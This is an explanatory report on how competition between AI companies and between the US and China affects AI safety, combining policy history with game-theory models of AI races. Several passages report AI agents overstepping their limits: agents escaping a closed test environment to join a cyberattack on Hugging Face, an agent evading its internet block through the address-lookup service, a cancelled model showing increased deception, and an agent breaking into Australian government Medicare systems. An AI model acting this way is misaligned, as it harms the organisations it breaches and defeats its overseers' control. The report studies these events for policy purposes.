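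The argument behind the clause is that a safeguard protects the public less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. If anyone can download a model that helps to design a cyberattack, one company's refusal to provide the same help prevents few attacks. But protections can decline across the industry when several companies adopt this reasoning. If one developer releases a model with weak protections by mistake, a second may lower its own to slightly above that level, and a third to slightly above the second, each truthfully claiming to be safer than the one before. The requirement to stay above the rival slows this decline but does not stop it. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself, when it has a commercial reason to favour one answer.

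In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to hold back more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them. The new version weakens that central promise and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave competition as the reason, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic denies its commitment to safe development has changed and says its safeguards prevent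 the misbehaviour that might call for a pause.

A company that weakens its safety promises has not necessarily weakened its safeguards yet. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and its public statements of August and November 2026 describe stricter measures. California law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to explain material changes to them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the "catastrophic" risks in California's law and the "systemic" risks in the EU's AI Act in a single process, so a decision to match a careless rival could create legal problems in both places. But the frameworks still matter, because regulators in both places leave the companies to write much of the standard.

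### Shorter tests

There is some evidence that competition has affected the tests themselves. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had in some cases cut safety testing of its newest models from months to days. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. The Washington Post had earlier reported that OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May 2024. OpenAI launched that model one day before Google's annual developer conference.

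Both accounts rest largely on unnamed insiders. Shorter testing is also not necessarily worse, because automated tools can now do in hours what took people weeks. Still, people with direct knowledge said that the release date was set first and testing had to fit it, which is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing.

OpenAI dropped another test in the same revision that introduced its clause on rivals. Fortune reported that the company would no longer test models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people on a large scale, and would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. This loosened OpenAI's safety policy, but its stated reasons don't link the change to a competitor.

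### Trump's reluctance

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk, who also head leading American AI companies, publicly agreed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had just talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers.

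Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some guardrails were possible but named none, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails", provided America kept its edge over China. When Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, he again said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

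These remarks are the best evidence that rivalry with China has held back American safety policy. The president himself cited that rivalry more than once while refusing a request from the companies that stricter rules would burden. Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

It is harder to know what he would have done without China. He had opposed most AI regulation before R1 appeared, and many of his supporters oppose it on principle. He did, however, sign the voluntary White House Accord at the end of the month. Rivalry with China probably explains part of his position, and it also gives him a patriotic argument for a policy he already preferred.

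### Two pauses and a cancelled model

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is the main evidence on the other side. In July, thousands of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and stopped it.

The company then paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the pause covered reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor far more of its models' activity, and estimated that the monitored work needed about 20% more computing as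 a result, which is a considerable increase because frontier developers are short of chips.

The new controls failed on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. It used the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find one another. This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing the stricter controls (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

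During that second pause, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described more deception than before and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The cancellation is a stronger example of restraint than the pauses, because the model had not attacked anyone and OpenAI gave up a launch over a problem its staff found in tests.

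OpenAI says that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The setback was real but limited. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, between the two pauses, so it had a new flagship to sell while it worked on the next one. The second pause lasted 11 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November, about a month after the cancelled model was due. Google and Anthropic did not wait for OpenAI, and released Gemini 4 Argon and Fable 5.2 over the same period.

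OpenAI also had strong self-interested reasons to stop. Its agents had breached other organisations' computers, including government websites in the United States and Australia, and more such attacks would have brought lawsuits and perhaps stricter laws. The episode shows that a company will accept delay when its own models cause visible damage. It includes only one example of OpenAI accepting delay for a danger that had not yet materialised, GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company made even that decision during a public scandal.

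OpenAI now argues that restraint by one company is not enough. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, partly so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

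### Moonshot's filter

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model, to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a test of hacking ability from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

Filtering the training data makes sense for a developer that publishes its weights, because users can remove a learned refusal fairly easily but would have to teach the model anything it never learned. But filtering also makes a model less competitive, because the ability to find flaws in software is useful to honest programmers too. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points by filtering, even though it was behind the American leaders.

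However, Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the increase in hacking ability. The new model improved on its predecessor by 48 points with the filter, and would have improved by 57.5 without it. Moonshot then published the weights for anyone to download. The filter is evidence against the claim that Chinese developers will sacrifice nothing for safety. But it is poor evidence that competition leaves safety unharmed, because a model that scores 81% can do a great deal of damage.

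These cases suggest that competition has done the most damage to commitments about future dangers. Companies qualified their promises in 2025 and early 2026, when the risks still looked hypothetical to many people. They tightened some of their safeguards after Mythos's hacking abilities and the summer's attacks had made the risks concrete. If that pattern holds, it is worrying for dangers that might not appear on a smaller scale first.

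### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

American companies seem to set their schedules more in response to one another than to China, though they often mention China when they talk to politicians. The people who told the Financial Times about shorter tests named American competitors. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on the eve of a Google conference. The Axios report on the August pause compares OpenAI with Anthropic and finds that both had slowed some releases but "neither is stopping".

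OpenAI and Anthropic compete more directly with each other than with Chinese AI firms, which earn far less than either of them. The two American firms sell to the same businesses and recruit the same researchers, and a customer unhappy with Claude can switch to GPT within hours. The best Chinese models lag by about three months, which is a long time in a market where the lead can change several times in a season.

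R1 is the strongest counterexample. It affected OpenAI's product and Nvidia's share price within three weeks, and Chinese open-weight models have improved since. A Chinese model can put pressure on American prices without being the best. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* also estimates the American lead at months rather than years, so a long American pause could erase it.

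The two rivalries appear to affect different decisions. Competition among American firms affects launch dates, testing time and company promises. Competition with China mainly affects what the US government is willing to require, as Trump and Johnson both made clear. If this is right, an agreement between the United States and China would not by itself slow the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would remove the main argument against a domestic law that could slow it. An agreement among the American companies alone would ease the pressure on their schedules, but each would still have to consider how long the Chinese developers would stay behind.

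### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

The American argument depends on the assumption that China has the same goal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, and that talk of a race could create one.

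Statements by Chinese political and business leaders support both sides. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to both the development of AGI and its risks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. These are company ambitions, and American executives state similar ones. The government's main plan from the same period, "AI Plus", sets targets for the use of AI across the economy. It aims for more than 70% of the country to be using new AI devices and agents by 2027.

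China's use of its chips is better evidence of its intentions than its speeches are, and it points towards an industrial policy aimed at widespread use of AI. China has several competing AI companies, and its local governments built so many data centres that much of the new capacity reportedly stood idle in early 2025. A state determined to reach superintelligence first would probably concentrate its scarce computing power on one or two developers. This evidence does not rule out a secret programme, and the plan could change quickly if Beijing concluded that the Americans were about to reach superintelligence.

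Xi has also sounded more cautious than Trump. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the Chinese leader's position. But China has less to lose from caution, because a general slowdown would help whoever is behind. An offer to accept limits on Chinese development that outsiders could check would be much better evidence of what Beijing wants.

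The rivalry can affect safety even if China isn't seeking superintelligence. CSIS describes both governments as wanting the best commercial models while fearing that such models could threaten their own security. That is enough to make each reluctant to slow down alone. The disagreement over China's aims matters more for how a negotiation might go. A government that wants AI in its factories and hospitals could accept a limit on the most extreme systems with little change to its plans, but one that is trying to reach superintelligence first would have to give up its goal.

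## When does rivalry force countries to race?

Defenders of a fast American AI programme often say the United States has no choice, because China would win if America slowed down. Whether they are right depends on what each government expects to gain or lose from each combination of choices. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes those expectations explicit. In some models, two sensible governments that both fear a disaster still race towards one, while in others they stop, and small changes in the assumptions can determine which happens.

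### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, although both would have been better off if both had cooperated. A government in this position would race if it expected its rival to race, to avoid falling behind. It would also race if it expected its rival to pause, because it could then win easily. Even a fully reliable promise to pause would therefore not change its decision.

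In the trust game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare gets nothing. If both hunt the stag, or both chase hares, neither gains by changing course alone, so both outcomes are stable. A government in a trust game would pause if it were confident enough that its rival would pause too.

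In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to analyse rivalry between states, as Dasdan (2026) recounts in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Players can end up cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly, care enough about the future, and can detect and punish a defection. But this would do little to prevent a race if the first country to build superintelligence wins permanently, because there would be no next round.

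Some AI executives describe their position as a trust game. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange as the starting point for one of their models in *Racing to Ruin*. Governments may have different goals than companies do.

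### The prize, the number of teams and what they know

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

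The model accounts for the size of the prize through enmity, which is 0 when a team doesn't care who wins and 1 when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The table shows the model's results for a case in which dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
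|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% risk of disaster | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 42% | 83% |

A smaller prize reduces the risk in every row, because teams cut fewer corners when they mind losing less. More teams usually increase the risk, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than the speed gained by cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

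Teams can take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. A leading team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions until the rival would no longer gain by cutting further. At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 leaves it with a 30% chance of a safe result. Teams that know nothing about anyone's skill can't adjust their risk-taking to how close the contest is. By this reasoning, public rankings that put Chinese models about three months behind American ones could encourage risk-taking on both sides.

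The teams in this model choose their precautions once. They learn how skilled their rivals are, but they cannot watch a rival break a promise and respond to it. The model therefore does not show that governments should avoid monitoring one another.

### Two equal states

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is worse than a rival's victory when enmity is below 1 and equally bad when it is 1. The main reason to pause is that human extinction might be much worse than coming second. A small example with two choices, racing and pausing, shows how much this difference matters.

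Suppose two equally capable states are trying to build superintelligence. Each can race, or pause for long enough to make its work safe. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. A disaster subtracts C from each state's total, where C is how bad they think it would be. A winner that raced causes a disaster with probability 15%, and one that paused never does. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 80% of the time. The 80% is an assumption, and nobody has measured it.

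Each state's average payoff follows from these numbers:

- If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5.
- If both race, each has a 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 chance of a safe win, and the risk of disaster is 15% whoever wins. The payoff is 0.425 − 0.15C.
- A state that races alone has a 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 chance of a safe win and causes a disaster with probability 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Its payoff is 0.68 − 0.12C.
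- A state that pauses alone still wins 20% of the time, but its rival causes a disaster with probability 0.12. Its payoff is 0.2 − 0.12C.

Against a rival that pauses, racing is better if 0.68 − 0.12C is more than 0.5, which is true when C is below 1.5. Against a rival that races, racing is better if 0.425 − 0.15C is more than 0.2 − 0.12C, which is true when C is below 7.5. The table gives an example of each of the three resulting cases.

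| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Racing alone | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.52 |
| Pausing alone | 0.08 | −0.28 | −1.00 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.175 | −1.075 |
| Stable outcome | Both race | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

Below 1.5, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states would be better off if both paused. Between 1.5 and 7.5, the states are in a trust game, where mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable. Above 7.5, each state does better by pausing, even if its rival races.

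C is how much worse a disaster is than losing, divided by how much better winning is than losing. A government that thinks defeat is nearly as bad as extinction has a C close to 0, and it will race no matter how frightening the disaster is. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed this attitude.

In the middle case, the outcome depends on how much each state trusts the other to pause. The more a state fears disaster, the less trust it needs. With C at 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 73% likely to pause, but with C at 4, 26% is enough.

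### Leaders and laggards

The example is a special case of a model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They allow one state to be ahead of the other. They also vary the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes a race harder to predict. Their model has four strategic situations:

| Situation | Stable outcome | When it arises |
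|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both states pause | Both see the cost of disaster as very high |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Both prefer a mutual pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival's victory outweighs fear of disaster, especially when the two are nearly level |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader expects to win without taking risks, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake it |

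Subversion cannot occur in the example above because the states are equal. Suppose instead that one state would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice, and that C is 3. In the model's main case, with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to about 33% by racing while the leader pauses. That raises its payoff from 0.10 to about 0.13, even after accounting for the risk of disaster. The leader still prefers to pause. If the states were equal and C were still 3, both could pause.

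If this describes the United States and China, an American pause could tempt China to speed up. The record so far does not fit the pattern well. There is little sign that China is sprinting, and it is the American president who has refused to slow down.

The thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. For equal states, a lone racer has an 82% chance of winning in the main case, and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers that chance to 68% and the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Because cutting corners is then less likely to win the race, a much milder fear of disaster is enough to make pausing sensible.

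The 15% risk has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys of AI researchers, including one of more than 2,700 people in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. But the respondents were estimating the risk from AI in general, not comparing the risk if states race with the risk if they pause. A pause would also not actually reduce the risk to zero.

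The paper also argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. It cites scientists' warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence predates President Trump's return to office and his reversal of Biden's policy. It is also of little use for estimating C, which depends on how governments compare a disaster with defeat. Two of the seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

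### Would winning be worth it?

The case for racing usually assumes that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments understand it and care most about survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race would defeat its own purpose.

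AI can give a country a decisive advantage only if it improves so suddenly that rivals have no time to catch up, and if it can overcome their nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival that saw a project to build such AI coming would regard it as a threat to its existence, and might attack before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this danger only if its rival didn't understand superintelligence, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race. If the rival didn't understand superintelligence, there would be no race. Hiding the project would be very difficult, since it would need huge data centres. And if the rival expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

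Espionage can leave the leader with nothing to gain from racing, because a rival that steals the research keeps up with little effort. The rival has a stronger reason to attack if it can't steal the research.

A state that avoided war would still have to keep control of the AI system it had built. The sudden improvement that creates a decisive advantage also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, and a system able to defeat the world's armies would be the most dangerous one to lose control of. Even a system that obeyed orders could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect, because the few people in charge of it would be more powerful than every other institution in the country.

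Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments are in a trust game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so an agreement could work even if each side could check the other only imperfectly.

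The argument is strong against people who accept its premises, but its conclusion depends heavily on illustrative payoffs. An example in the same paper supports the opposite conclusion. The United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it estimates a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build the system. Restraint is rational only if it makes the rival sufficiently less likely to continue.

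The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for racing on safety grounds. He argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to work on safety at the critical moment, and then let it negotiate rules from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan works only if China stands by while America pulls ahead and the American government uses its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

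Aschenbrenner's argument fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a larger lead makes the leader more careful. But the lead has to be large, and it has to last even when the race makes the other side work harder. On present figures, the United States might have about three months to use for extra caution.

Neither side of this debate addresses ordinary competition. A government may want better software, drones and medicines without expecting to dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their case for restraint is much weaker for ordinary competition because the dangers are smaller.

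### When fear of disaster doesn't help

Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, from December 2025, two states are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence before the other does.

Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise both states suffer a disaster that costs each of them D. In the winner-takes-all case, the payoffs are:

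- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, if π is 50%, I is 1 and D is 10, each state wants to deploy first once V passes 2, but on average deployment does the leader more harm than good until V reaches 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the region extends from 2 to 102, because V must be higher before deployment benefits the leader on average, but each state still wants to deploy first once V passes 2.

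Distrust of the rival's safety work makes this worse. If a state thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, it will see early deployment as a way to protect the world. With D at 10, the "saviour premium" from deploying early is worth 1, which fully offsets the downside of deploying, so the state that fears disaster most may deploy first.

Tan's result differs from the earlier example, in which a high enough C always led to a pause, because pausing alone reduced the risk of disaster in that example. A state that paused alone still won 20% of the time, which lowered the risk from 15% to 12%. If a pausing state could never beat a racing one, the risk would be 15% whether it paused or raced. C would then cancel out of the comparison, and racing would always be the best reply to a racing rival.

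A mutual pause would still be stable once C passed about 2.3, because a state that broke it would create a new danger. Tan excludes this possibility by assuming that the rival accelerates. The model therefore explains why fear alone might not end a race near its finish, but it gives no reason to think states could not agree to stop earlier.

It also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's pauses after its agents attacked other companies are a partial counterexample, though they were short and concerned OpenAI's own models.

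### Slowing down without stopping

States and companies can slow AI development without halting it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study pacing in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where two firms slow down so that safety research and institutions can keep up. In their model, each firm can set its speed at any moment to any level between 0 (a halt) and 1 (full speed).

A firm's capability is its total progress so far, and the frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a steady speed, g, slower than the firms' maximum. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. It is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold and tends to rise as the frontier moves further above it. If the firms pause when the frontier is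 already above the threshold, the danger therefore lasts until the threshold catches up.

The result depends on three more numbers. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability grows, and shrink at a lower rate, β, as its rival's grows. The third number, the effective hazard, is a single rate that summarises the danger of racing from the safety threshold.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
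|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. These numbers are only illustrative.

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, both firms do better by racing, even after allowing for the danger, so they are not trapped in a race they would like to leave. The race may still be bad for the public, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

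The upper boundary is the growth that a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. Above it, the danger is so great that a firm benefits from slowing down alone, even temporarily. Between the boundaries, the firms are in a trust game again.

Pacing requires the leader to slow down while the follower continues at full speed, and the two pace together only after the follower has caught up. American officials would find that hard to accept. If the frontier is already far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to race forever. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But in the version of the model where the hazard rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the safety threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can advance.

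#### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals can see a new model only when its developer deploys it. During the delay before deployment, a firm can break a pacing arrangement unnoticed. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. Its rival can race in response but cannot go faster than the cheating firm, so the lead lasts.

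When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. The delay is a practical problem because the leading American companies already have stronger models than they have released. Evidence about internal models, perhaps from outside evaluators working within the companies, would shorten the delay, but comparisons of public models would not.

More visibility does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin*, the July paper, models two firms for which stopping is permanent and neither knows whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If the firms have little trust that their rival is rational, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both stable, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, slightly faster detection can make things worse, because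 each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and stopping first is safe only if detection is fast.

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms in both papers, and suggest only that the results may extend to states. The September model describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than it describes the US and Chinese governments. A government may accept years of lost revenue to avoid military defeat, and it may also worry about its citizens' lives, which the firms in the model ignore.

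### Europe, companies and disagreement about risk

Most of these models have two players, and none treats Europe as a player. Roussel and colleagues defend this simplification on the grounds that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. The EU has about 5% of the world's AI computing power and few frontier developers, so it is not currently a third racer.

Europe is closer to a bystander than a competitor. In the worked example, a state that could never win would get 0 if both rivals paused and −0.15C if both raced, so it would prefer a mutual pause at any value of C. Europe has more at stake than this suggests, because it would benefit from safe AI built elsewhere and would probably prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. It can change the rivals' payoffs by setting conditions on access to its market or to the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. The model by Armstrong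 and colleagues suggests that the danger would usually increase if Europe became a serious competitor.

The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker, but the United States cannot simply choose to pause while several companies compete with one another and Congress has not agreed on a law. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that politicians facing elections may act against their country's long-term interest. Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying that promotes the story of a race with China comes from the technology industry, which benefits from lighter rules.

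Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that such talk could create a race. The warning applies best to a trust game, where two governments that are willing to pause may both race because each wrongly thinks the other is unwilling. In a prisoner's dilemma the talk would change little, because both would race anyway.

It is also doubtful that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. A smaller advantage makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the thresholds for equal states in Roussel and colleagues' main case fall from about 1.6 to 0.8 and from about 8.9 to 5.9. But governments act on what they believe, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could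 make a crisis more dangerous.

Disagreement about the risk may be the hardest problem. Suppose two governments both set C at 10, so they agree on how bad a disaster would be, but one thinks racing carries a 15% risk and the other thinks 2%. With the 80% assumption unchanged, the first government's thresholds are 1.5 and 7.5, so it always pauses. The second's are about 18 and 73, so it always races. Better diplomacy would not help much, because the second government would race even if it trusted the first completely, but shared evidence about the risk might help.

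In these models, the same two rivals can race or pause depending on the prize, the risk and what each can see of the other, so rivalry alone does not make a race inevitable. But none of the models derives its payoffs from the behaviour of real governments, so we cannot use them to determine whether Washington and Beijing are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game.

They also suggest a question for any government that says it has to race: would it stop if it were certain that its rival had stopped? In a trust game, it would. Trump's wish to keep America's lead over China suggests that he might not, at least while he believes the danger is small. Xi has not given a clear answer either.

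## Which safety problems can no single government solve?

A country that doesn't develop frontier AI can still be harmed by systems built elsewhere. Australia has no frontier developer, but in June 2026 an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government learned of it in September.

Four problems cross borders: late warnings, open weights, discoveries that several laboratories can make, and mismatched national rules. A government acting alone can do much more about some of these than others.

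### Harm that arrives before the warning

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

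According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an OpenAI agent reached four Australian government systems. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of earlier runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

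The direct harm was small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or kept a way back in. The delay is more worrying, because about twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the break-in and did not tell Australia for another four. The company says it wanted to send a complete account but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

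No existing law clearly required OpenAI to notify the Australian government. Australia's rules on data breaches and critical infrastructure place the duty to report on whoever holds the data or runs the system, and Services Australia could not report a break-in it had not noticed. California's SB 53 applies to developers, but most of its reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a statistics portal probably does not qualify. Even if it did, OpenAI would have had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the EU's rules, reports go to European authorities. In its report on the parliamentary hearing in October, the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) says each company decides at its own discretion whether to notify a government.

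OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told that hearing that the company would support a legal duty, because companies would no longer have to decide alone. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no duty yet and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

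An Australian law could shorten the four weeks in which OpenAI knew and Australia did not. It would do less to shorten the weeks before OpenAI knew, which depended on how closely the company monitored its agents in the United States. Australia could require good monitoring from companies that do business there, which might influence OpenAI but not a developer with no Australian customers. If dozens of countries wrote such laws separately, a company with a runaway agent would have to work out which governments to tell, in what form and by when, while it was still investigating.

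An incident channel between governments would not have solved this by itself, because the US government could have passed on a warning only if OpenAI had told it about the breach.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can publish a model's weights under the law of one country, and people all over the world can then download them. If the United States and the EU banned the release of open-weight models with strong hacking abilities but China allowed it, Americans and Europeans could still download the Chinese models.

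In April 2026, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also called Z AI, could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China, describes both events and adds that a few thousand dollars of computing can remove the model's safeguards. The American developer competes with Zhipu and had an interest in portraying the model as dangerous, but the US standards agency, NIST, also judged it the best open-weight model so far at hacking. Anthropic's restraint thus delayed public access to this level of ability by about five months.

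The United States had already put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed foreign companies, but this did not stop Americans from downloading what Zhipu released for free.

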